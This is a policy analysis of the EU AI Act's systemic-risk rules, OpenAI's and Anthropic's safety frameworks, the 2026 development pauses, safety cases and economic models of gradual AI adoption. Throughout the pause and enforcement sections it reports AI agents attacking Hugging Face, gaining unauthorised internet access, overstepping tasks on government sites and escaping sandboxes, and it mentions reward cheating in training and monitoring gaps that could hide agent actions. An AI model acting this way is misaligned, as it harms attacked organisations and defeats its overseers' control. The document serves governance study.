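### Compute and users as measures of risk

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would reach this threshold in about 29 days. According to Recital 111, the total includes computation used to improve the model before release, such as generating artificial training data. The Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary as technology changes.

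Training compute is useful for a precautionary rule because a company knows the figure before anyone has used the model. But it is only a rough guide to capability, and it does not measure how people will use the model. The figure for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations stays the same however many copies its provider runs.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include the size and quality of the training data, the model's autonomy and scalability, the tools it can use, and how many business users and end users it has. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market.

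In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, and propose a way to count them. Providers with many users would report each month how many people had used each model through a chat window or an API, the connection other software uses to send requests to a model. The regulator would then add up the figures from all the companies that offer that model.

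This method works well for chatbots but badly for agents. Röttger and colleagues count API users rather than requests because one user may make many requests, so a company that runs a million agents through one account could count as one user. They also leave out people whom a model affects indirectly, such as a customer whose bank uses it to decide on a loan, because counting them would put almost everyone online within the major models' reach.

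Röttger and colleagues argue that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes", though it makes smaller harms more widespread. Their main concern is bias, such as a popular chatbot that nudges millions of people towards one political opinion. They are probably right about that kind of harm. Agents with permission to move money or delete records are different, because a shared trigger could make all of them act on the same day. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that use in critical settings such as health care and infrastructure may create systemic risk, but they leave it outside their study.

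| Source of systemic risk | What comes closest in the criteria | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Many running instances | Autonomy and scalability | The number of copies running at once |
| Correlated failures between models | Nothing, because the Commission classifies each model separately | Flaws that several companies' models share |
| Dependence on one supplier | The number of business users | Whether those users have an alternative |

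The last gap could produce odd results. A model used by 10,000 restaurants to write menus would meet the presumption of high market impact, while a model with 300 customers would not, even if those customers were the power companies of 27 countries and none could operate without it. The Commission could still designate the second model after an overall assessment, but the low user count would give it little reason to begin one.

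The Commission can fix some of this without a new law, because Article 52 lets it update the criteria in Annex XIII. It could ask providers how many instances of a model they run at peak and how many essential services would stop within a day if the model failed. Correlation between models is harder to add, because it is a property of several models together and the Act has no procedure for classifying a group.

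### What providers have to do and prove

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed, or will cross, the threshold. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. If it cannot demonstrate this, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. The burden of proof is therefore on the provider, as it would be under the Wingspread statement. But a provider that fails to meet this burden only takes on extra duties and can still sell the model.

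Article 55 contains four such duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. It must report serious incidents and possible remedies without undue delay, and it must protect both the model and its hardware from attack. Recital 115 adds that the reporting duty covers incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use.

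These are standard risk management tools, like the monitoring and repairs at HSE's hypothetical chemical plant. They could have helped at OpenAI in 2026. If OpenAI had been required to report the forbidden internet access that staff noticed around 26 May, outside experts might have been brought in six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But staff would first have had to recognise the access as a serious incident, and they continued the test even after the alert of 27 June.

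Providers can follow the Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. Those that do not follow it must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying. Under the Code, providers are to consider a wide range of risks, but four have priority: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

For each model, a company that has signed the Code commits to specifying what would make a systemic risk acceptable, determining whether the model's risks meet those criteria, and using the result to decide whether to go on developing, selling or using the model. It also commits to safety measures that keep the risks acceptable. Leading developers already had their own risk thresholds, but the Code makes deciding whether to proceed part of how signatories comply with the AI Act.

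Risk management allows a serious risk to be acceptable, although a company can make its criteria more or less precautionary. Suppose a company will accept a model that attacks an outside computer in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test runs, and it sees no attacks in 1,000 runs. If someone has to prove that the model is too dangerous, the model passes. But a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking in each run has a 37 per cent chance of producing the same result. If the company has to prove with 95 per cent confidence that the model meets the limit, it needs about 3,000 runs without an attack.

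A regulator reviewing a company's criteria should check both the limit and whether inconclusive evidence counts in the company's favor. A strict-looking limit offers little protection if the company can pass by running too few tests.

### The power to restrict or withdraw a model

The Commission usually begins with a request for documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 92, it can demand access to the model and its source code, and fine a provider that refuses.

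Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The article requires only that these stronger measures be "necessary and appropriate", which on its face is a looser test than the one for mitigation. If the provider promises a remedy during talks, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter.

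| Rule | Approach | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption above 10²⁵ operations | Precaution, but only over classification | The provider must show that its model poses no systemic risk |
| Designation of other models | Risk management | The Commission must find equivalent capabilities or impact |
| Evaluation, mitigation, reporting and security | Risk management | The provider must show that it complies |
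| Acceptance decision under the Code | Risk management, unless the criteria demand proof of safety | The provider judges its model by its own criteria |
| Mitigation at the Commission's request | Mild precaution | The Commission needs a substantiated concern, but not proof of harm |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Precaution, if the harm is still uncertain | The Commission must justify the measure as necessary and appropriate |

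Unlike a new medicine, a general-purpose model can go on sale without prior approval, and the Commission must then justify removing it from the market. The company bears the burden of proof only where little is at stake.

Withdrawing a model also does more harm as more people depend on it. When Anthropic suspended two of its models for 19 days in June 2026, customers could switch to its older ones. If hospitals and power companies had no substitute, a sudden withdrawal could cause a serious failure. The Commission would then face the problem that Steel's consistency requirement addresses, because both the model and its removal might be dangerous. The Commission's power to order a withdrawal is most useful early, when few essential services depend on the model, but that is also when the Commission has the least evidence of harm.

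### The precautionary principle in EU law

The EU treaties name the precautionary principle as a basis for environmental policy, and EU courts and lawmakers have also applied it to health and food safety. The AI Act rests instead on the treaty power over the single market. Its articles on classification, systemic-risk duties and withdrawal do not name the principle, though withdrawing a model before anyone has proved harm would be precautionary.

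The Commission's 2000 communication, which calls for proportionate and reviewable measures, shows how the Commission might use this power. If tests suggested that a model could break into other companies' computers, the Commission might first ask the provider to switch off the model's access to outside systems. A clinic could then keep using the model to summarise patients' notes. Full withdrawal would be proportionate if the provider could not separate the dangerous ability from the harmless ones.

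A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, but Article 93 sets no date for reviewing a withdrawal. To follow its own policy, the Commission should include a review date in any request to withdraw a model and name the evidence that would allow the model to return.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that if a company calls its own system very dangerous, it should not put the system on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She also suggested that such claims might be marketing. Her rule is simpler and more precautionary than Article 55, which lets a provider release a dangerous model if it has reduced the risks enough. But her rule would also reward companies for keeping quiet about danger, which would undermine the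 duty to report it.

### Whether the Act covers the right models

Some critics think the rules are precautionary without a clear enough target. Hacker and colleagues cite two earlier works, by Keller and colleagues and by Kutterer, that tie the label of systemic risk more to precaution under uncertainty than to any identified threat to a system's stability. They also cite other scholars who fear that overlapping risk assessments under several EU laws could stifle innovation.

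One objection to the compute threshold is that it can make a company pay for tests and paperwork that make little difference to anyone's safety. A company that used 10²⁵ operations to train a model that only a few research laboratories ever use would still have to notify the Commission and either meet all the duties or prove that the model was an exception. Even so, this burden is much smaller than the loss of a useful product, which is the harm that critics of the precautionary principle usually have in mind.

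Hacker and colleagues are more worried about what the Act leaves out. They point out that research on systemic risk in finance focuses on how institutions affect one another, whereas the Act ties the risk to the capabilities of single advanced models. They distinguish four levels at which systemic risk can arise: one widely used model, several models that fail together, a model built into a large online platform, and a model built into an institution such as a bank or a police force. They think the Act's definition is too narrow for many of these cases, especially those involving less advanced models.

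Which risks the rules cover depends on what it means for a risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. The phrase could refer to kinds of harm that only the most advanced models can cause, but this would exclude almost everything, since older models can also help with a cyberattack. It could refer to harms that are much more likely or more severe with advanced models. Or it could cover any harm from abilities that advanced models have, even if older models have them too. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broad reading but conclude that the second fits the law best.

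The second reading makes a flaw less likely to count as a systemic risk under the Act the more widely models share it. This is a problem for correlated failures. Suppose a bank uses a new model and buys an old one as a backup, and both misread the same unusual payment instruction equally often. The backup would then fail at the same time as the new model. But because the new model is no worse than the old one, the risk is not specific to advanced models and falls outside the definition.

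In Ross and colleagues' experiments on simulated traders, more capable models made more similar errors. If the same holds for dangerous actions, correlated failure would be more likely with advanced models and could meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. A provider could test for it only by comparing its model with its competitors' models, which Article 55 does not explicitly require.

Hacker and colleagues also warn that an older model could lose its classification when a better one appears, because it may no longer be among the most advanced, even if people use it exactly as before. The fixed compute threshold reduces this danger, because a model that has crossed it stays above it until the Commission changes the figure. The danger is greater for models whose classification depends on comparison with their rivals.

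The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, however simple their technology. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They would define systemic risk in AI to cover any model that can cause large harms that spread, and then decide separately which companies should bear the duties. Lawmakers could then exempt small companies while still recognising that their models may be dangerous.

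Changing the definition would not be enough to address risks that no single company can see. Reed and colleagues point out that a risk may come from how several suppliers' technologies interact, and may appear only once a customer uses the finished product. The developer knows the model's weaknesses and the customer knows its uses, but neither knows both. They conclude that each company's responsibility should depend on what it knows and controls. For fleets of agents from different companies, someone would also have to test the agents together, and the regulator could require this before essential services rely on them.

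### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office made its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions went to developers the Commission did not name and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

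In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had attacked other organisations. Both companies have signed the Code of Practice. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research before putting them on the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model.

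Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, a company that loses control of a model cannot escape the law by calling the episode research. But the duties would begin only after containment had failed. That may be soon enough when engineers can rebuild the servers and replace the passwords, but it would be too late for irreversible harm.

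The Act also contains wording that might allow earlier action. Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development", and Recital 110 refers to the model's entire lifecycle. The Commission could argue that a provider has to control such risks before release, but the provider could reply that these words apply only to models that already meet the definition, and that a research model does not.

A provider that breaks the rules can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Because this limit does not rise with the harm, a fine alone gives a company no more reason to avoid a catastrophe than to avoid a moderately serious accident. The power to stop a model therefore matters more for the worst risks.

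The Commission has not yet used that power against either company. It says it has only sent requests for information and is assessing the replies, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The article also cites a Bloomberg report, whose unnamed sources expect formal investigations to begin in December 2026 or January 2027. They add that the Commission could treat the attacks as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts accepted that argument, the Act would cover internal research, when a company can still keep its agents apart.

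## Developers' safety thresholds and the pauses of 2026

Developers made most of the decisions that stopped AI work in 2026, and they had written their own rules for when to stop. Most of these rules share a basic design, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The developer names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it and tests its models against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards or stops.

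### The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, with two thresholds for each category. A model reaches *High* if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and *Critical* if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model, and must also have them during development for a Critical model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

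OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A society could recover from either, so the framework applies to harms well short of ruin. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the risks OpenAI tracks, including that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". A sudden harm would meet this criterion even if people could later repair it.

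One weakness of OpenAI's framework is that it does not specify how reliable the safeguards must be, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out. If a safeguard stopped 99 of 100 attacks, OpenAI's leaders could decide that the risk was sufficiently minimised or that it was not, and either decision would be consistent with the framework.

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It has four thresholds:

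- The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons.
- It replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to invent new weapons of this kind.
- It has enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- It can do the work of Anthropic's whole research staff, or it dramatically speeds up AI progress.

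None of these is specifically about cyberattacks, so Anthropic has no separate threshold for a capability that can make a model Critical at OpenAI.

For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do and what it thinks the industry should do. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet that standard if other developers do not. Every three to six months it publishes a report that must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This approach is risk management, although the recommendations for the industry would put the burden of proof on developers.

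A threshold also protects people only if the developer applies the safeguards it requires. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025 but did not run them on contractors' chats until April 2026.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. The company had promised to keep risks acceptable whatever its competitors did, even if that meant pausing. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

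Anthropic's reason was that total risk depends on all developers. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The fact that competitors would continue does not by itself show that a pause would increase the danger. Suppose three developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3 per cent. If one developer stops, it falls to about 2 per cent. The pause would increase the danger only if the average risk from the other two rose above about 1.5 per cent, perhaps because they lost access to the first developer's safety research. This could happen, but Anthropic would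 have to show that it was likely.

Comparing one's own risk with everyone else's is also dangerous, because each developer can say that it adds little to the risk others already impose, and if they all reason this way, none of them stops. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. If such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must agree to it, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

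Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. It will delay if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its main competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. In other situations, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

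OpenAI has left itself a similar exception. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI gives the change at Anthropic qualified support. It would rather companies were honest about their limits than made commitments they would not keep, but it warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. An Anthropic insider points out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always been able to revise the pledge and had said it might do so if rivals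 did not make similar commitments.

### Astra's staged release

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold for cybersecurity. A model crosses this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

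Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. The pause was precautionary, but for each activity it lasted only until that activity met the new requirements.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test with 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. In another test, its attack on a well-protected browser ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold.

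OpenAI released the model two days later because it judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the strongest cyber functions. OpenAI planned to give more people access later, for defensive work, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Restricting access reduces the number of possible attackers. Suppose 10 million people use Astra, and one in 100,000 would try to attack someone with it. If everyone had the strongest functions, there would be about 100 attackers. If only 1,000 people had them, the chance that the group included an attacker would be about 1 per cent, and OpenAI could monitor the group much more closely. A ban would also remove this risk, but it would keep the functions from people who could use them to find and repair flaws. Staged access falls between a ban and general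 release, and OpenAI can expand the group as it learns more.

The limit matters because the safeguards on the general version are imperfect. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The actual danger is probably lower, because similar attempts tend to fail together and OpenAI has other safeguards, including software that checks for misuse.

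Access limits do less to prevent harm Astra might cause on its own initiative. The general version can still be a very capable attacker, and OpenAI relies on training and monitoring to stop it from attacking. The company tested whether it would attack by using decoy targets and the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but an agent that recognised the decoys might behave differently with real targets.

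### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic acted first, in April, before the summer's attacks became public. It was concerned about *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Some tasks rewarded cheating, and the company was creating new ones faster than staff could check them. It froze changes to its main training environments for about a month, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Staff found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments and reinstated the faulty ones only after repairs.

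OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. The company immediately stopped its leading models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites the early evidence about Astra as a reason for slowing down. Staff reviewed the stopped work case by case and restarted it once it met stricter rules for isolation and monitoring. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it checks. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

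Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. A mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and halted its riskier training environments for several weeks.

It resumed outside tests on the new condition that testers check before each test that the model cannot reach the internet, monitor it as it works, and make sure that its task is possible. The last requirement addresses one cause of the Hugging Face attack. By 31 August Anthropic had resumed most reinforcement learning, using software that detects attempts to escape, but some environments still needed manual review.

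The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out in a letter that Anthropic's earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its checks before release gave no warning of such severe misbehaviour.

OpenAI paused again around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Reports had also emerged that OpenAI agents had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites. This pause covered training, testing and internal use of the company's most capable models. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

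Before restarting training on 1 October, OpenAI cut it off from the internet and had teams of agents try to break out of its systems. Some succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI made repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

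In late September OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorisation in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited Astra as an example of a model that the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

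Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. It said the delay was unrelated to any security incident, according to TechCrunch's coverage of an OpenAI proposal.

The companies made all these decisions themselves, including when to resume. Only the August restrictions on Astra followed directly from a capability threshold. GPT-6.1 Astra's developer shelved it because of tests before release, but most of the other halts came only after incidents, which would be too late if an incident caused ruin.

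Anthropic's summer halts also show that a company may pause without having promised to do so. But most of the pauses lasted only weeks and covered only part of the work, so they provide little evidence of what either company would do if a pause lasted a year and a rival took the lead.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It wants these documents to eventually become full safety cases, but says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be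 difficult.

The proposal would reverse the burden of proof within a company. People who wanted to continue a run would have to show that it was acceptably safe, whereas OpenAI let its test continue after the alert of 27 June because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. The standard of proof is still a risk-management standard, because "acceptably safe" allows some risk.

Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If three reviewers each had a 20 per cent chance of approving a dangerous run and judged independently, all three would approve it less than 1 per cent of the time. If they all relied on the same misleading test, the chance could be close to 20 per cent. Vetoes would also stop some safe runs, about 27 per cent of them if each of the three reviewers independently rejected one in ten.

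All the reviewers would work for the developer, which profits from continuing. OpenAI suggests making the managers in charge of training answerable for the safety case in their performance reviews. This might make them more careful, but they would still be judging their own company's work. The change in the burden of proof would mean much more if an outside reviewer had a veto.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public use (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). But by 18 November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

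On 30 November OpenAI proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A common rule could solve the problem that led Anthropic to drop its pledge, because a company that stopped would not fall behind its rivals. But OpenAI left open who would enforce it, and without enforcement each company would still have to trust the others to stop.

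### Whether capability thresholds detect scale and dependence

Capability thresholds mostly measure what a model can do, so they may miss dangers that come from how many copies are running or who depends on them. The two frameworks differ somewhat in what they would detect:

| Change | OpenAI's cyber threshold | Anthropic's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| A model gets better at breaking into protected systems | Could cross it | No specific threshold |
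| A company runs a million copies instead of a thousand | No effect | No effect by itself |
| Agents gain access to sensitive systems | No effect | Could cross the sabotage threshold |
| Hospitals come to depend on one supplier | No effect | Matters only if the model could commit catastrophic sabotage |

Anthropic gives more weight to how a system is used. It calls its criteria "capability or usage" thresholds, and the one for sabotage includes how much people rely on a system and what the system can access. Its risk reports must also cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But the sabotage threshold is about an AI system that works against its users, so a supplier outage that stopped every hospital's software would not cross it.

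The Hugging Face attack shows that a test of one agent can miss what a group can do. None of the roughly 700 attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI had designated Critical, since Astra was the first to be designated and took no part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues think that the group did things no single agent could have done. A developer has to test its agents together to learn whether they can cross the threshold as a group. OpenAI has begun to do something like this by having teams of models try to escape and to contact agents that they should not be able to reach.

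A company can also increase its use of a model without changing the model's capability. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added information to Astra's safety documents about "dots", which are agents that run all the time and use the existing model. A framework could require a new decision before that kind of growth, as well as updated documents.

Safeguards can become a shared dependency. Astra's monitoring software can stop a task if it detects signs of unauthorised behaviour, and OpenAI warns that it will sometimes stop legitimate work. If a faulty update made the monitor flag ordinary requests, it could stop many customers' agents at once, much as CrowdStrike's security software crashed the computers it protected. OpenAI could reduce this risk by releasing changes to the monitor in stages.

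OpenAI is rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and could add thresholds for use. It might require a new safety case whenever the number of agents on one model grows tenfold, or before an essential service gives up its last alternative to that model. OpenAI could count the agents from its own records, but it would have to ask customers whether they still have an alternative.

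## Proposals for gradual adoption and for a ban on superintelligence

Most of the pauses of 2026 came after an incident and lasted only weeks. Two proposals involve delays that would begin before any incident and last much longer. One is an economic model in which industries adopt a new technology gradually, over decades. The other would prohibit developing *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms all humans at most mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

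### A model of gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should switch to a technology that speeds up growth but may turn out to be harmful. In their model, every sector starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster.

The new technology may have a hidden danger. If the danger appears (a "disaster"), every sector that uses the technology suffers damage, and some can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, because a model that writes better also produces more convincing disinformation.

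Nobody knows at first whether the danger exists, but each year without a disaster makes its existence less likely. Suppose the initial chance that it exists is 20 per cent, and that a danger that exists takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 quiet years the chance falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent. The quiet years are informative only because the model assumes the danger would appear fairly soon. If it took 200 years on average, 20 quiet years would lower the chance only to about 18 per cent.

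A sector should switch once its extra output from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from getting trapped:

G > μ × λ × η × C

Here G is the extra output per year, μ is the current chance that the danger exists, λ is the yearly rate at which an existing danger appears, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and C is the total loss if it is trapped. With the numbers above and η at one half, μ, λ and η multiply to 0.005. A sector should therefore wait until its yearly gain is at least 0.5 per cent of what it would lose by being trapped. Sectors with little to lose switch first, and the others follow as μ falls.

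### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

An illustration, which is not from the paper, shows why waiting can be better. A country is deciding whether to adopt a technology now or in a decade. There is a 20 per cent chance that the technology has a hidden flaw, which would become apparent at the end of the first decade. If the country has adopted the technology by then, there is a 50 per cent chance that it cannot stop using it. Amounts are in billions of pounds, and D is the damage if the country cannot stop using the flawed technology.

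| | Adopt now | Wait a decade |
|---|---|---|
| First decade | +10 | 0 |
| Second decade, no flaw (80 per cent) | +10 | +10 |
| Second decade, flaw, able to stop (10 per cent) | 0 | 0 |
| Second decade, flaw, trapped (10 per cent) | −D | 0 |
| Average total | 18 − D/10 | 8 |

Adopting now is better if the damage, D, would be below £100 billion. If D is £60 billion, the country gains an average of £12 billion by adopting now and £8 billion by waiting. If D is £150 billion, the average gain from adopting now is only £3 billion, so the country should wait. If it could always stop using the technology, it would have no reason to wait.

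If the technology improves so fast that all the second-decade gains and losses double, the average becomes 26 − D/5 for adopting now and 16 for waiting, so adopting now is better only if D is below £50 billion. A country that faces damage of £60 billion should now wait. Faster progress raises the later gains whether or not the country waits, but it raises the damage only for a country that adopted early.

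Acemoglu and Lensman find the same effect when the potential damage is large. In their main example, the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent. By their formula, the first sectors switch to the faster technology after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one, but its adoption falls behind after about 22 years.

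The effect reverses if the damage is smaller than the technology's output. A trapped sector then still produces something of value, and if the technology improves quickly, the sector will soon be better off than it was with the old technology. Anyone who uses the model to argue for slowing down AI therefore has to show that the damage would be both hard to reverse and large compared with the benefits.

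### Taxes and restricted sectors

In the model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy, which would give it a strong incentive to adopt early.

A tax on using the technology could correct this if the government set a different rate for each sector. In the slower-growth example, if the damage in a sector would be four times its output and its companies would bear half of that damage, the formula gives a tax of about 71 per cent of the sector's output at the start and 19 per cent after 30 years without a disaster. A single rate for all sectors would delay adoption but not change the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest instead letting low-damage sectors adopt freely and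 making high-damage sectors wait until a set date.

These policies are cautious, but they come from a cost-benefit calculation in which the model's planner compares average gains and losses and gives catastrophes no special weight. Precaution and risk management therefore need not disagree. If people can learn by waiting and cannot undo the harm, risk management may also recommend delay.

Acemoglu and Lensman's most doubtful assumption is that society learns at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. OpenAI did not recognise the flattery in an update to GPT-4o until after releasing it. If a danger appears only in use, a country that waits learns nothing about it and faces the same choice a decade later. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this problem and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors.

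The model also assumes that sectors become trapped independently of one another, so about half the sectors that use the technology can escape. If all of them depended on one supplier, they might all be trapped together. The planner considers only the average loss, which would be the same either way, so the model probably understates the case for caution when users share a dependency. Acemoglu and Lensman say their conclusions depend on a few numbers about which there is "a huge amount of uncertainty", so the 40 and 60 years are not forecasts.

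### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists have reached a broad consensus that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and once the plan has "strong public buy-in". The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released the statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

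The signatories come from across the political spectrum. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Acemoglu also signed. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

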